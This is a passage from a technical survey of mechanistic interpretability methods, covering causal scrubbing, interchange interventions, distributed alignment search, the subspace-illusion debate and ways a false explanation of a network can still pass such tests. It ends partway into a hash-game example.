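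The local test needs an explicit map τ from the network's activations to the high-level model's values. Interchange interventions don't need one, because an activation stands for whatever value the high-level model has on the same input. In the local test, researchers can learn τ from data, and they accept the explanation if any map satisfies the condition. τ must leave the output unchanged, because otherwise it could map every output to the same constant, leaving no variation to explain.

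A suitable τ may exist but be impractical to find. Suppose an activation is the input scrambled by a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. If the high-level variable is the input itself, finding τ requires finding a way to reverse that function.

Jenner developed the local condition from an earlier framework, described in *Research agenda*. The framework treats a computation as a series of steps that change a memory state, and an abstraction as a simpler state that keeps only some of the information. Two useless abstractions satisfy the condition trivially, one that keeps all the information and so repeats the computation, and one that keeps none. To fix this, Jenner proposes requiring that an abstraction be as small as possible and predict the aspects of the output that matter to the researcher.

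If the local condition holds exactly for every possible activation, it also holds for the computation as a whole, because correct steps can be chained together. Local checks and checks of the whole computation can give different results when researchers test only a sample of activations or accept approximate agreement.

### Five hard cases

Jenner and his co-authors compared how causal scrubbing, interchange interventions, local consistency and full causal abstraction treat several awkward explanations. The definition of path patching determines its results on the same cases:

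| Explanation | Path patching | Interchange interventions | Causal scrubbing | Local consistency | Full causal abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names one of two averaged copies | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects | Often accepts | Rejects |
| Calls everything important and computes nothing | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| Adds a mechanism that never affects the output | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
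| Has tiny errors that grow at each step | Cannot express it | Large error | Large error | Small error | Large error |
| Gives five identical parts different roles | Cannot express it | Rejects if several swaps happen at once | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |

Suppose a network averages two identical copies of a mechanism, but the explanation includes only one. Both copies give 10 on the current input and 20 on another. Causal scrubbing and path patching may take the omitted copy's activation from the other input, which changes the output from 10 to 15. An interchange intervention changes the included copy to 20, so the high-level model predicts 20, but the network again gives 15. The local test may take both activations from the same input. Their average is then 10, as the explanation predicts, so the explanation passes.

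Whether an explanation can leave out a redundant copy depends on its purpose. The two copies always agree on real inputs, so one is enough to predict the output, but someone who plans to edit the network needs to know about both. The stricter tests can also miss copies. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues point out that if the network takes a majority vote of the copies instead of averaging them, any set that contains a majority, such as three of five, has an AUE of 0. Path patching can therefore show that a set of paths is sufficient, but not that it is complete.

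An explanation can treat everything in the network as important by including a node for every part and having each node store everything it receives. Causal scrubbing then permits no swap that would change an activation, so the loss stays the same and the explanation scores 100%. In path patching, a hypothesis that all paths matter also explains 100% by definition. The other tests reject the explanation in which nodes only store their inputs, because such a model never computes the answer. But they would accept a complete copy of the network as its high-level model, which is just as uninformative. All the tests therefore have to be combined with a separate preference for small explanations.

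**An invented mechanism.** The small model from earlier outputs whether x1 or x2 exceeds 3. Its node C computes whether x3 is even, and the output ignores C. An explanation could be correct about everything else but wrongly claim that C computes whether x1 and x2 add up to 7. Swapping C's activation doesn't change the output of the network or the high-level model, so any test that compares only outputs accepts the claim. Local consistency and full causal abstraction reject it, because no map τ can determine the sum of x1 and x2 from whether x3 is even.

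Jenner's example of compounding errors is a network that simulates a double pendulum, whose motion is chaotic, and an explanation that describes the same calculation with less precise numbers. Suppose each step introduces an error of one ten-millionth and doubles any error already present. After 24 steps, the first error alone has grown to about 0.84, and all the errors together add up to about 1.7. A test that follows effects through to the output therefore finds a large error, while the local test adds up only the 24 new errors, for a total of 0.0000024. The local result fairly reflects that the explanation has the right rule for each step, but it would mislead anyone who wants to predict where the pendulum ends up.

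In the last example, five parts of a network each check whether the input is between 5 and 10, and the network outputs the majority answer. According to the false explanation, two parts check whether the input is at least 5, two check whether it is at most 10, one checks both, and the output is true only if at least four parts return true.

Swapping one part at a time never exposes the error. On the base input 7, all five parts are true. Replacing the first part's value with its value on the input 1 leaves four true parts in both the network and the high-level model, so both output "true". Replacing the first two parts' values together leaves three true parts. The network needs only a majority, so it still outputs "true", but the high-level model requires four and outputs "false".

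Early versions of interchange interventions allowed only one variable to change at a time and would have accepted this explanation. Later versions allow several to change and, like causal scrubbing, reject it. If the possible inputs are 1, 7 and 18, the original network outputs "true" a third of the time. In a scrubbed run with the reference input 7, four of the parts each have an even chance of receiving an activation from an input outside the range. The majority is then true in 11 of 16 cases, so the scrubbed network outputs "true" 11/48 of the time, or about 23%.

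The strictest test isn't the best choice for every purpose. Jenner notes that a stricter test may require a larger explanation, and that nobody knows how much strictness helps an explanation hold on new kinds of input. A researcher might also use an explanation to detect when a network starts to produce its usual behaviour by an unusual mechanism. The explanation should then fail on inputs where the network uses that mechanism, but too strict a test could force the explanation to include it.

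### What separate copies of each path add

Causal scrubbing can mix activations from more inputs than an ordinary interchange intervention can. In a graph where B receives the input A, C receives A and B, and D receives B and C, three paths lead from A to the output D: A-B-D, A-B-C-D and A-C-D. If a researcher replaces B with its activation on one source input and C with its activation on another, D depends only on those two sources and not on the base input, so no interchange intervention on this graph can make D depend on three inputs.

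In the treeified model, B has one copy that feeds D and another that feeds C, and each path has its own input:

output = D(B(x₁), C(x₂, B(x₃)))

C now receives A's value from x₂ and B's activation from x₃. This combination may never occur on a single input, so C's own activation may also be one the network never normally produces. An explanation can hold for every ordinary swap but fail on such a mixture.

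Jenner said that causal scrubbing is stricter than the other methods only because of treeification. One of causal scrubbing's developers replied in a comment that treeification makes the method more expressive rather than stricter, because it lets researchers state what they believe about individual paths. The developer added that researchers can also rewrite the graph in other ways, and that nothing makes the network's usual layout the correct one.

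Jenner agreed that separate paths allow more precise hypotheses, but doubted that rewriting in general does. He argued that if researchers may replace the graph with any other that gives the same outputs, their hypotheses no longer make precise claims about the original computation. The developer accepted that some applications might need to restrict which rewrites are allowed, including treeification.

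Both descriptions of treeification are correct, because treeification tests the hypothesis on the additional mixtures even if the researcher makes no claim about single paths, and the hypothesis may fail because of those mixtures. The extra strictness matters because real tests cover a limited set of activations. If the commuting condition held for every possible activation, each step would translate correctly whatever mixture it received, and the scrubbed output would also be correct.

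Like treeification, the recursive interchange interventions defined in *Causal Abstraction* can create such mixtures. In these interventions, the inserted activation comes from a run that already contained a swap. For example, a researcher could run the network on x₂ with B's activation from x₃, record C's activation, and insert it into a run on x₁. The output would be the same as in the formula above. *Causal Abstraction* describes path patching as a recursive interchange intervention on the connections between parts.

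### Causal scrubbing in the theory of causal abstraction

*Causal Abstraction* presents many interpretability methods, including causal scrubbing, as special cases of one theory. Causal scrubbing uses the researcher's interpretation graph only to choose swaps and never intervenes on it, so no intervention on the network has a counterpart in the graph. The graph therefore can't be the high-level model that the theory tests as an abstraction of the network, although that would be the obvious role for it.

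The theory instead describes causal scrubbing with a simpler high-level model that has only three variables: the input, the output and a switch. When the switch is off, the network runs normally. When it is on, every connection receives a scrubbed activation, and the behaviour should survive under this model. Ordinary ablations of everything outside a circuit have the same three-variable description. In this theory, a perfect scrubbing score therefore shows only that the behaviour survives a particular set of swaps, not that the interpretation graph is a causal abstraction of the network.

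The formal version also draws a separate random input for each unimportant connection, whereas Redwood Research's method uses one for all the unimportant nodes that feed into the same node. It compares outputs on each input, while Redwood compares averages. Either difference can change a score, so a result about the formal version may not apply exactly to Redwood's published scores.

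## Searching for the subspace that carries a variable

In an interchange intervention, the researcher must choose which part of the network to pair with each variable. If a variable lies in a direction that involves many neurons, every choice of single neurons is wrong, and a test may fail only because the researcher chose the wrong part. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu et al., 2023) proposed learning the direction or subspace by gradient descent, a method called distributed alignment search. It finds swaps that a search over neurons misses. But such a flexible search can also find a subspace that controls the output when swapped, even though the network never normally uses it, so a successful swap needs further checks.

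### Two variables in two neurons

Suppose that two neurons hold two variables, a and b, in the following way:

h = a(1, 1)/√2 + b(1, −1)/√2

Raising a increases both neurons' activations, while raising b increases the first and decreases the second. On the base input, a is 2 and b is 0, so the activations are (1.41, 1.41). On the source input, a is 0 and b is 2, so they are (1.41, −1.41). The researcher wants to change a to its value on the source input and keep b at its value on the base input.

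| Taken from the source | Activations after the swap | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1.41, 1.41) | 2 | 0 |
| Neuron 1 | (1.41, 1.41) | 2 | 0 |
| Neuron 2 | (1.41, −1.41) | 0 | 2 |
| First rotated coordinate | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

Neuron 1 has the same activation on both inputs, so swapping it changes nothing, even though it carries both variables. The inputs' activations differ only in neuron 2, so swapping it changes both variables. To change a alone, the researcher multiplies the activations by a matrix R with the rows (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. This matrix is orthogonal, so it rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths. The result, Rh, is (a, b), which is (2, 0) for the base and (0, 2) for the source. Replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's gives (0, 0), and multiplying by the inverse of R gives the activations in the last row.

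For an activation with any number of dimensions, the swap is

h′ = Rᵀ[(I − D)R h_base + D R h_source]

D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each of the k coordinates that come from the source and a 0 for the others. Rᵀ, the transpose of R, undoes the rotation. If R leaves the activation unchanged, the formula describes an ordinary swap of k neurons. If k equals the total number of coordinates, the formula replaces the whole activation, whatever R is.

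### Training the rotation

The researcher chooses a high-level model, a place in the network and a value of k, then repeats the following steps:

1. Draw a base input and a source input.
2. Swap the variable's value in the high-level model and record its answer, y*.
3. Run the network on the base input, taking k rotated coordinates from the source.
4. Adjust R by gradient descent to make y* more probable.

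The network's own weights stay fixed. Training minimises

average over pairs of −log p(y* | base, swap)

This objective closely tracks interchange intervention accuracy, so high accuracy on the training pairs may show only that the optimization succeeded. For a fairer test, the researcher freezes R and measures accuracy on new pairs. The test is harder if the new pairs also contain names or numbers absent from training, because a rotation fitted to particular inputs is then unlikely to work.

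### The first experiments

Geiger and colleagues trained a small network to judge whether two pairs of objects have the same relation, written (w = x) = (y = z). For example, the answer is true for A, A, B, B, where both pairs match, and false for A, B, C, C, where only one does. They hypothesized that the network computes each equality and then compares the results. In the first layer, the learned rotation reached 100% accuracy, while the best groups of neurons found by brute-force search reached 60% and the neurons closest to the learned rotation reached 73%. In the third layer, the learned rotation was close to chance. These figures are the best of three runs, measured on training pairs, but the gap in the first layer is large.

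The researchers then trained a second rotation inside the subspace they had found, to test whether that subspace encoded the objects instead of the relation between them. For the equality w = x, they could not isolate the identity of w, and accuracy stayed at about 50%.

The same check gave a different result for a version of BERT that predicts whether one sentence follows from another. The two sentences differed in one word, such as "taxi" in the first and "car" in the second. One subspace reached 100% accuracy for the variable "the first word entails the second", but a second rotation split that subspace almost perfectly into one part for each word. The subspace therefore held the two words, from which later layers could compute the relation, so its label was wrong despite the perfect score.

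Geiger and colleagues also ran the search on untrained networks with random weights. Accuracy stayed at chance in small networks but rose when the hidden layer was much larger than the 16-dimensional input. A wide network apparently contains enough accidental structure for the search to use.

### Prices in Alpaca

Even when the rotation was learned, researchers still had to try different values of k, the size of the subspace. In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) made k learnable too and applied the method to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They told the model to say yes only if an item cost between two given amounts. Each activation had 4,096 dimensions, so the rotation matrix had 16.8 million entries.

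They compared four high-level models, all of which solve the task perfectly. Each score below is the best across the layers and token positions they tried. The last column rescales the scores so that 0% is the score of a random rotation and 100% is Alpaca's own accuracy on the task, which is 85%.

| Intermediate variables | Accuracy | With a random rotation | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the price above the lower limit? | 90% | about 50% | 114% |
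| Is it above the lower limit? Is it below the upper one? | 86% | about 50% | 103% |
| The midpoint of the two limits | 70% | about 60% | 40% |
| The two limits as a pair | 72% | about 60% | 48% |

The first two explanations fit much better than the others. A score can exceed 100% because a swap sometimes moves the model from a wrong answer to a right one. Successful subspaces needed only 5% to 10% of the dimensions.

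The best evidence that the rotation generalized came from testing it on new prices. Wu and colleagues trained it on the range from $5.49 to $8.49 and tested it on $2.51 to $5.51. Accuracy was 94% on the first range and 95% on the second. It was still 83% both when they put irrelevant text before the instruction and when they asked for "True" or "False" instead of "Yes" or "No".

A network with the same architecture but random weights shows why these checks matter. The search reached up to 69% accuracy on it, although always giving the most common answer would have scored 66%. It could even find a subspace that moved probability to the words "dog" and "give". But accuracy fell to 0% on every check with changed inputs, and on another network with random weights.

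### Changing one attribute and no others

A subspace may carry more than the intended variable. RAVEL, a benchmark from 2024, tests for this with facts about entities such as cities. Suppose a researcher replaces Paris's values in the language subspace with Tokyo's. The model should now answer "Japanese" when asked about the language of Paris, but it should still place Paris in Europe. RAVEL scores the first requirement as "cause" and the second as "isolation". Swapping the whole activation would do well on cause but fail isolation.

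*Bucketing the Good Apples* applies a version of distributed alignment search to the language attribute in Llama-3.1-8B, training the subspace both to control that attribute and to leave the others unchanged. Accuracy on held-out cities was only 14.3%. When the researchers sorted the cities into groups within which swaps worked, they found one group of mostly English-speaking cities and one of mostly Spanish-speaking cities, with about 98% accuracy in each. This is weak evidence that the subspace carries language, because swapping the language between two English-speaking cities should not change the answer, so a subspace with no effect would also pass. Training seems to have protected the other attributes by finding a subspace with little control over language.

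The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), from 2025, compares methods for finding variables across several models and tasks. Distributed alignment search did best, while sparse autoencoder features did no better than ordinary neurons. MIB also scores a subspace by the effects of swapping it, so the ranking does not show whether the network uses the highest-scoring subspaces.

### What an intermediate score can mean

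Sorting inputs was more informative in a logic task. *Bucketing the Good Apples* trained GPT-2 small to compute "(p and q) or r", where each of the three statements is true half the time. At one early position, a subspace paired with the final answer scored 78%. The inputs split into two groups depending on whether "p and q" was true, and swaps worked well within each group but badly between them.

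This is what would happen if the subspace carried only r. After a swap, the network would combine r from the source with "p and q" from the base, while the high-level model would give the source's answer. The two can differ only if the source's r is false, which happens half the time, and if the inputs disagree about "p and q", which happens 3/8 of the time. Expected accuracy is therefore

1 − (1/2 × 3/8) = 13/16, or about 81%

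This is close to the measured 78%. The researchers made "p and q" a separate variable, repeated the procedure, and recovered the full set of intermediate steps.

In another task, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct read ten short statements, such as who filled a cup with what, and answered a question about one of them. The hypothesis was that the model finds the right statement by its position. Swapping the whole activation succeeded in both directions for only 24% of input pairs. The explanation worked mainly for the first three statements and the last. A rule based on these positions picked out inputs on which accuracy was 90%, and a classifier using sparse autoencoder features raised this to 98%.

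### Adding six months to August

In *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), Feucht, Haklay and colleagues used learned subspaces to find out how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model represents months in a circle, so it could move six steps around the circle, or it could add 6 and 8 to get 14 and then convert 14 into February.

They trained subspaces for the starting month, the number of months to add, and the answer, all at the last token of the question. Eight dimensions were enough for the best results on months. Just before the MLP in layer 18, swapping the starting month worked more than 95% of the time. Just after the MLP, accuracy for the starting month was about 80 percentage points lower, while accuracy for the answer reached 100%. This suggests that the MLP combines the two inputs.

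To find out what the model computes, the researchers swapped activations between different tasks. Activations from "6+8=" made the model answer months questions with "February" about as reliably as it normally answers them. Activations from a months question made the model complete an addition prompt with the months question's sum, or with that sum plus 100, in more than 60% of cases. The sums 3 and 15 both lead to March, but they produced different numbers, so the activations carried more than a position on a circle of months.

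These results are stronger evidence than a high score on a single task, because Feucht and colleagues trained each subspace on only one task, so the training did not reward transfer between tasks. They also traced the addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of that MLP, which is separate evidence for the mechanism.

### The subspace illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that a swap can change the output in exactly the predicted way even if the network does not use the subspace. Their smallest example has one input, x, and three hidden neurons:

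h = (x, 0, x)

output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

Neuron 3 carries x to the output. Neuron 1 also holds x, but it is called disconnected because its value doesn't affect the output. Neuron 2 could affect the output but is always 0, so it is called dormant.

Now take a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, and swap along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2. The base activations are (1, 0, 1). The source differs from them by 4 in neuron 1 and by 0 in neuron 2. A swap along a direction spreads the difference along that direction, so it adds 2 to both neurons:

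(1, 0, 1) + (2, 2, 0) = (3, 2, 1)

output = 0·3 + 2·2 + 1·1 = 5

The output is the source's value, although the swap never touched the neuron that normally carries it. If the researcher had swapped neurons 1 and 2 completely, the activations would have been (5, 0, 1) and the output would have stayed at 1. The partial swap changes the output only because it turns a difference in the disconnected neuron into a change in the dormant one.

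In general, let u be a disconnected direction that differs between the inputs, and d a dormant direction that does not. Both have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. Swapping along (u + d)/√2 adds

½ [u·h_source − u·h_base] (u + d)

Later layers ignore the part along u but respond to the part along d.

MLPs in transformers have plenty of disconnected directions. In GPT-2 small, each MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least three quarters of its dimensions have no effect on what it writes. Makelov and colleagues looked for the illusion in the indirect-object task. They searched for a direction that carries the order of the two names, first in the MLP of layer 8, which earlier work had found unimportant for this task, and then in the residual stream just after it:

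| What the researchers swapped | Fall in logit difference | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

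If the logit difference falls by more than 100%, the model prefers the wrong name on average. Swapping the learned direction in the MLP removed nearly half of the logit difference, but swapping the whole MLP activation, which includes that direction, slightly increased it. Removing the disconnected part of the direction also eliminated most of its effect. The direction in the residual stream passed both checks, but swapping it had more effect than swapping the whole stream, so the size of the effect does not measure how much the network normally relies on that direction.

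Makelov and colleagues also show that swapping along one direction is approximately equivalent to a simple edit of the layer's weights. This may explain why earlier researchers could change a fact by editing a layer that does not seem to store it.

### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Several developers of distributed alignment search rejected this conclusion. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue that such directions reflect how networks represent information. Activations naturally vary in directions that the next layer ignores, and Wu and colleagues see no reason to reject a representation because part of it lies in those directions.

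They also argue that removing the disconnected part can make a faithful direction look like an illusion. In the three-neuron network, neuron 3 really carries x, so its direction, (0, 0, 1), is faithful. Removing the disconnected part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping along this vector changes the output from 1 to only 1.8, instead of 5, which is 20% of the original effect.

This figure depends on the length of the remaining vector. Makelov and colleagues define a swap with a vector of length 1, and after rescaling to that length the output is 5, so neuron 3 passes. The illusory direction also passes, because the network has only one output and the same direction, (0, 2, 1), therefore remains in both cases. Without rescaling, the illusory direction keeps 40% of its effect, more than the faithful one does. The check therefore cannot distinguish faithful directions from illusory ones in this network.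 In an MLP that writes 768 numbers, the remaining directions can differ, which gives the check more information.

Makelov and colleagues call the roles of the three neurons artificial, because a different rotation of the hidden layer would make the illusory direction look faithful and the others look disconnected or dormant. They think real networks are different. Their argument implies that nearly every MLP between two parts that communicate a variable would contain such a direction, and they find it implausible that all these MLPs represent the variable.

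The two groups also disagree about measurement. Wu and colleagues reproduced the search and got 70% accuracy in the residual stream but 4% in the MLP, which they regard as a failure to find anything. They point out that the logit difference can mislead, because lowering the right answer's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 halves the difference without changing any answer. Makelov and colleagues anticipated this objection and argue that several parts often contribute to one signal. A part that removes half of the logit difference therefore matters even if it cannot change the answer alone, since three such parts together would.

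The reply's own results support using a continuous measure. When Wu and colleagues searched each attention head in layer 8 separately, they changed 0% of answers every time. Searching the two heads that earlier work had singled out together changed less than 20%, while searching the layer's whole attention output changed about 48%. Wu and colleagues conclude that the heads jointly carry the order of the names, and counting changed answers hides each head's contribution.

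The two groups disagree little in practice about the MLP in layer 8, since neither would accept the learned direction as the network's normal mechanism. Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to a second experiment, on factual recall, where Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Such a direction only has to produce one fixed answer, so it may be unrelated to how the model stores facts.

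### When the map can be any function

Distributed alignment search uses a rotation R, which assumes that variables lie in flat subspaces. The theory of causal abstraction does not require this. A researcher could replace R with any invertible function φ, swap coordinates of φ(h), and apply the inverse of φ.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without limits on φ, almost any algorithm for a task matches almost any network that solves it. Their theorem rests on five assumptions:

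- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs give different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to pair with the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The result depends mostly on the second and third assumptions. If every input produces a different activation, φ can identify the input and encode the value of any variable the algorithm would compute from it. After a swap, the inverse of φ can return an activation that leads to the algorithm's answer. The map then works like a lookup table, and the network may not follow the algorithm at all.

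The assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues show that the second almost certainly holds for transformers with random weights if activations are exact real numbers. The third can fail in theory, but in practice language models seem able to produce nearly every token.

A proof that a map exists does not mean that training can find it, so they also ran experiments, using reversible neural networks as φ and measuring accuracy on held-out pairs. In the task with two equalities, rotations again did much worse in the third layer than in the first, while nonlinear maps did almost perfectly in every layer. On a network with random weights, the nonlinear maps reached more than 80% accuracy.

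Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on the indirect-object task. The algorithm they looked for uses the order of the names to determine which one occurs twice, then outputs the other. Nonlinear maps reached 100% accuracy on models of every size with random weights, even though none of these models can do the task. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map was nearly perfect throughout training. Rotations became more accurate roughly as the model did.

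The held-out pairs used the same names as the training pairs, so they did not expose the problem. When the researchers tested with different names, accuracy was low. The maps had probably learned to handle particular names, the kind of memorisation that the theorem permits.

Even a rotation may supply part of the solution. Sutter and colleagues found that a rotation sometimes scored higher than the network did on the task itself. Some networks encode variables nonlinearly, and researchers who use only rotations would miss those variables. But if they allow a sufficiently flexible nonlinear map, they might find variables that the network does not encode.

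### Activations that the network never produces

The swap in the two-neuron example produced a = 0 and b = 0. If the network only produces activations in which one of the two variables is 2, later layers have never received this combination. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that swaps very often create activations that the network doesn't produce on its own.

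Suppose that the natural activations fill a disc of radius r around the origin. Take the first coordinate from the point (r, 0) and the second from (0, r). The result is (r, r), whose distance from the centre is

√(r² + r²) = 1.41r

It therefore lies outside the disc. The same can happen with any shape except a box whose sides are parallel to the coordinates. Grant and colleagues also measured the effect in language models. Three kinds of altered activations differed from natural ones by more than two natural samples differed from each other: those produced by a learned swap in the Alpaca experiment, those reconstructed by a sparse autoencoder, and those to which the researchers had added the average difference between two classes.

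An unnatural activation does no harm if the next layer ignores the unusual part, or if later layers respond only to a variable's sign and the sign stays the same. It can be misleading if it switches on a part that is normally silent. Grant and colleagues give an example with a neuron that computes

max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The natural activations for class A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and those for class B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). This neuron is 0 on all four, and the network recognises class A with two other neurons. The average difference between the classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first class B activation gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The network now outputs class A, as the researcher hoped, but the two neurons it normally uses to recognise class A are 0, and the output comes entirely from the neuron that was 0 on all four natural activations.

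The damage may also stay hidden until the context changes. In an extended version of the network, another input supplies a value v to a third class, C. The altered activation still gives class A when v is 0.5, but when v is 0.9 it gives class C, which the unaltered network would not choose. A researcher who tested only v = 0.5 would consider the intervention a success.

### Proposed remedies

Grant and colleagues add a penalty to the training of the rotation. For each swap, they find natural inputs on which the variables already have the intended values, average their activations, and penalise the distance between this average and the swapped activation:

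total loss = swap loss + ε × distance from the natural average

The weight ε controls how strict the penalty is. In the Alpaca experiment, a small ε made the swapped activations more natural without reducing accuracy. In an artificial task with ten classes, training the rotation with a version of the penalty alone reduced the divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 99%. Rotations trained this way also transferred better to classes with a different spacing. Across runs, the divergence explained 73% of the variation in accuracy on the new classes.

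The penalty reduces both harmless and harmful differences, and a swapped activation that is close to natural ones can still turn on an inactive neuron. Grant and colleagues therefore also suggest testing swaps in varied contexts and checking which neurons become active. The average can also be an activation that the network never produces, as in mean ablation.

Another safeguard is to derive the direction without optimising for the output. Makelov and colleagues calculated the direction in the residual stream that would most shift the name movers' attention from one name to the other. Swapping along this direction reduced the logit difference by 111.5%, not far from the 140.7% of the learned direction. Because the calculation started from a known step in the circuit, it supports the claim that the network uses this information at that step. The method also requires knowing part of the circuit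 already, which distributed alignment search was supposed to make less necessary.

For guidance on nonlinear maps, Sutter and colleagues draw on the older debate about probes, where researchers also had to choose between a simple tool that misses information and a powerful one that memorises it. Options from that debate include measuring how well the map can fit arbitrary labels, reporting accuracy for maps of increasing complexity, and favouring maps with a short description, though none of these settled the matter for probes. Sutter and colleagues advise using linear maps when there is reason to think a variable is linear, and otherwise weighing accuracy against complexity case by case.

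## How a false explanation can pass

A flexible search can find swaps that succeed even though the network does not work as the researcher supposes. A false handwritten hypothesis can also pass, because the dataset may lack the inputs that would expose it or the hypothesis's errors may cancel out in the average. Most of these failures have a partial remedy, but no remedy detects every false explanation.

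### Features that agree on the data

If two features sort the dataset into the same classes, they permit the same swaps and get the same score. Suppose a model completes sentences such as "When Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him" or "her", and every sentence in the dataset has one male and one female name. "The first name is male" and "the second name is female" are then true of the same sentences, so no swap within this dataset can show which of them the model uses.

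Features that nearly agree are almost as hard to separate. Suppose a model outputs feature A, which is the correct answer and is true half the time. A researcher names feature B instead, which differs from A on 1% of the inputs in each class. Scrubbing keeps B the same, so A changes only if exactly one of the two inputs is an exception:

2 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0198

The error rate rises from 0 to about 2%, compared with 50% after shuffling, so the wrong feature recovers 96% of the loss.

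Researchers can fix this problem by adding inputs on which the two features differ, such as sentences with two male names. Redwood Research describes this kind of mistake as a common way for a hypothesis to be partly correct. How much it matters depends on what the explanation is for. Confusing the two features matters little to a researcher who uses the model only on sentences with one male and one female name, but a researcher who wants to predict its behaviour on other sentences may be badly wrong.

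### A node that hides an algorithm

Mergesort and quicksort are two ways to sort a list. Mergesort divides the list in half, sorts each half and merges the results. Quicksort picks one element, separates the smaller elements from the larger ones, and sorts each group. The two are extensionally equal, meaning they give the same output for every input. If the interpretation graph has a single node for "the sorted list", that node has the same value under either method, so the test permits the same swaps. A perfect score isn't an error in this case, but the researcher can't tell from it which method the network uses.

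The test can distinguish the methods if the hypothesis describes their intermediate steps. Suppose a network uses mergesort, and part P holds the sorted first half of the list. A researcher who thinks the network uses quicksort claims that P holds the elements smaller than the first one. For the list [3, 1, 4, 2], those are 1 and 2. They are also 1 and 2 for [3, 2, 1, 4], so the hypothesis permits replacing P's activation on the first list with its activation on the second. But P holds [2, 3] on the second list. Merging this with the sorted second half of the original list, [2, 4], gives [2, 2, 3, 4] instead of [1, 2, 3, 4].

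Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues (2023), in *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, tested a small program that compares two digits from 1 to 9. A hypothesis with a different formula got a perfect score because both formulas gave the same answer for every pair of digits. Such formulas can disagree on other inputs. For positive numbers, x1 > x2 and x1² > x2² are equivalent, but if x1 is −3 and x2 is 2, only the second is true. Scheurer and colleagues conclude that an interpretation is "only as reassuring as the most malicious implementation compatible with it". They do not consider this a defect of causal scrubbing, since a more specific hypothesis fixes the problem. However, when one algorithm seems the obvious choice, researchers may forget how little a single node specifies.

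### Errors that offset each other

A more serious failure occurs when a hypothesis passes even though its outputs differ from the model's. Scheurer and colleagues illustrate this with inputs of two bits. The correct answer is their XOR, which is 1 if exactly one bit is 1. The model returns the first bit, and the false hypothesis is that it returns the second. Scrubbing therefore takes the model's output from a random input with the same second bit, whose first bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

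| Input | Correct answer | Model's output | Model's error | Average error after scrubbing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |

Both averages are 0.5. This model is no better than guessing, so the loss after shuffling is also 0.5. Calculating the loss recovered would therefore mean dividing zero by zero.

The second example involves a model that does better than chance. The task is to add up a list of numbers, the last of which is always −1 or +1. The model's total is always 2 too high, so its average absolute error is 2. According to the false hypothesis, the model ignores the last number. Scrubbing replaces that number with a random choice of −1 or +1:

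- Half the time the number stays the same, and the error is still 2.
- A quarter of the time −1 replaces +1. The total falls by 2, which happens to correct the model's mistake, and the error is 0.
- A quarter of the time +1 replaces −1, and the error is 4.

The average is

(1/2 × 2) + (1/4 × 0) + (1/4 × 4) = 2

The error after shuffling is 6, so the false hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss. With squared errors, the model's loss would be 4 but the scrubbed loss would be 2 + 0 + 4 = 6, so the test would reveal the mistake.

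This kind of cancellation can happen only if the model makes errors, because some swaps must improve its answers. If the loss is already 0 on every input, no swap can lower it to offset the damage from a bad one. Scheurer and colleagues therefore advise particular caution with models that do poorly on the task.

### Scoring each input

The simplest remedy is to compare losses on each input before averaging. In the XOR example, the expected loss then differs by 0.5 on every input. In the addition example, the loss changes by 2 in half of the runs. Even this comparison can miss a difference, since totals of 8 and 12 are equally wrong if the correct total is 10. Comparing the scrubbed model's output with the original model's output, rather than each with the correct answer, also solves that problem.

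Redwood Research still compares averages, so that an explanation doesn't have to account for noise. Comparing each input separately would penalise even the correct hypothesis about the neuron with two features, because scrubbing moves the neuron's interference errors to different inputs. If the aim is to learn why a model does well on average, it may not matter which inputs its random errors fall on.

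A memorised rule that neither helps nor harms on average can look like noise in the test data but could ruin the model's answers on other data. A researcher who hopes to predict such failures needs to know about the rule. Average loss is a reasonable measure for a claim about average performance, but it is weak evidence about a mechanism unless the researcher also checks individual inputs. Researchers at Redwood had begun checking individual inputs by the time Scheurer and colleagues published their examples.

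### A hypothesis that supplies the answer

Scrubbing can also raise a model's score by giving it information it never had. Redwood Research shows this with a game in which the model sees a number and has to guess the last bit of its hash. A hash function scrambles a number so thoroughly that this bit looks random. Each input also states whether the game is in EASY or HARD mode, and the two modes are equally common:

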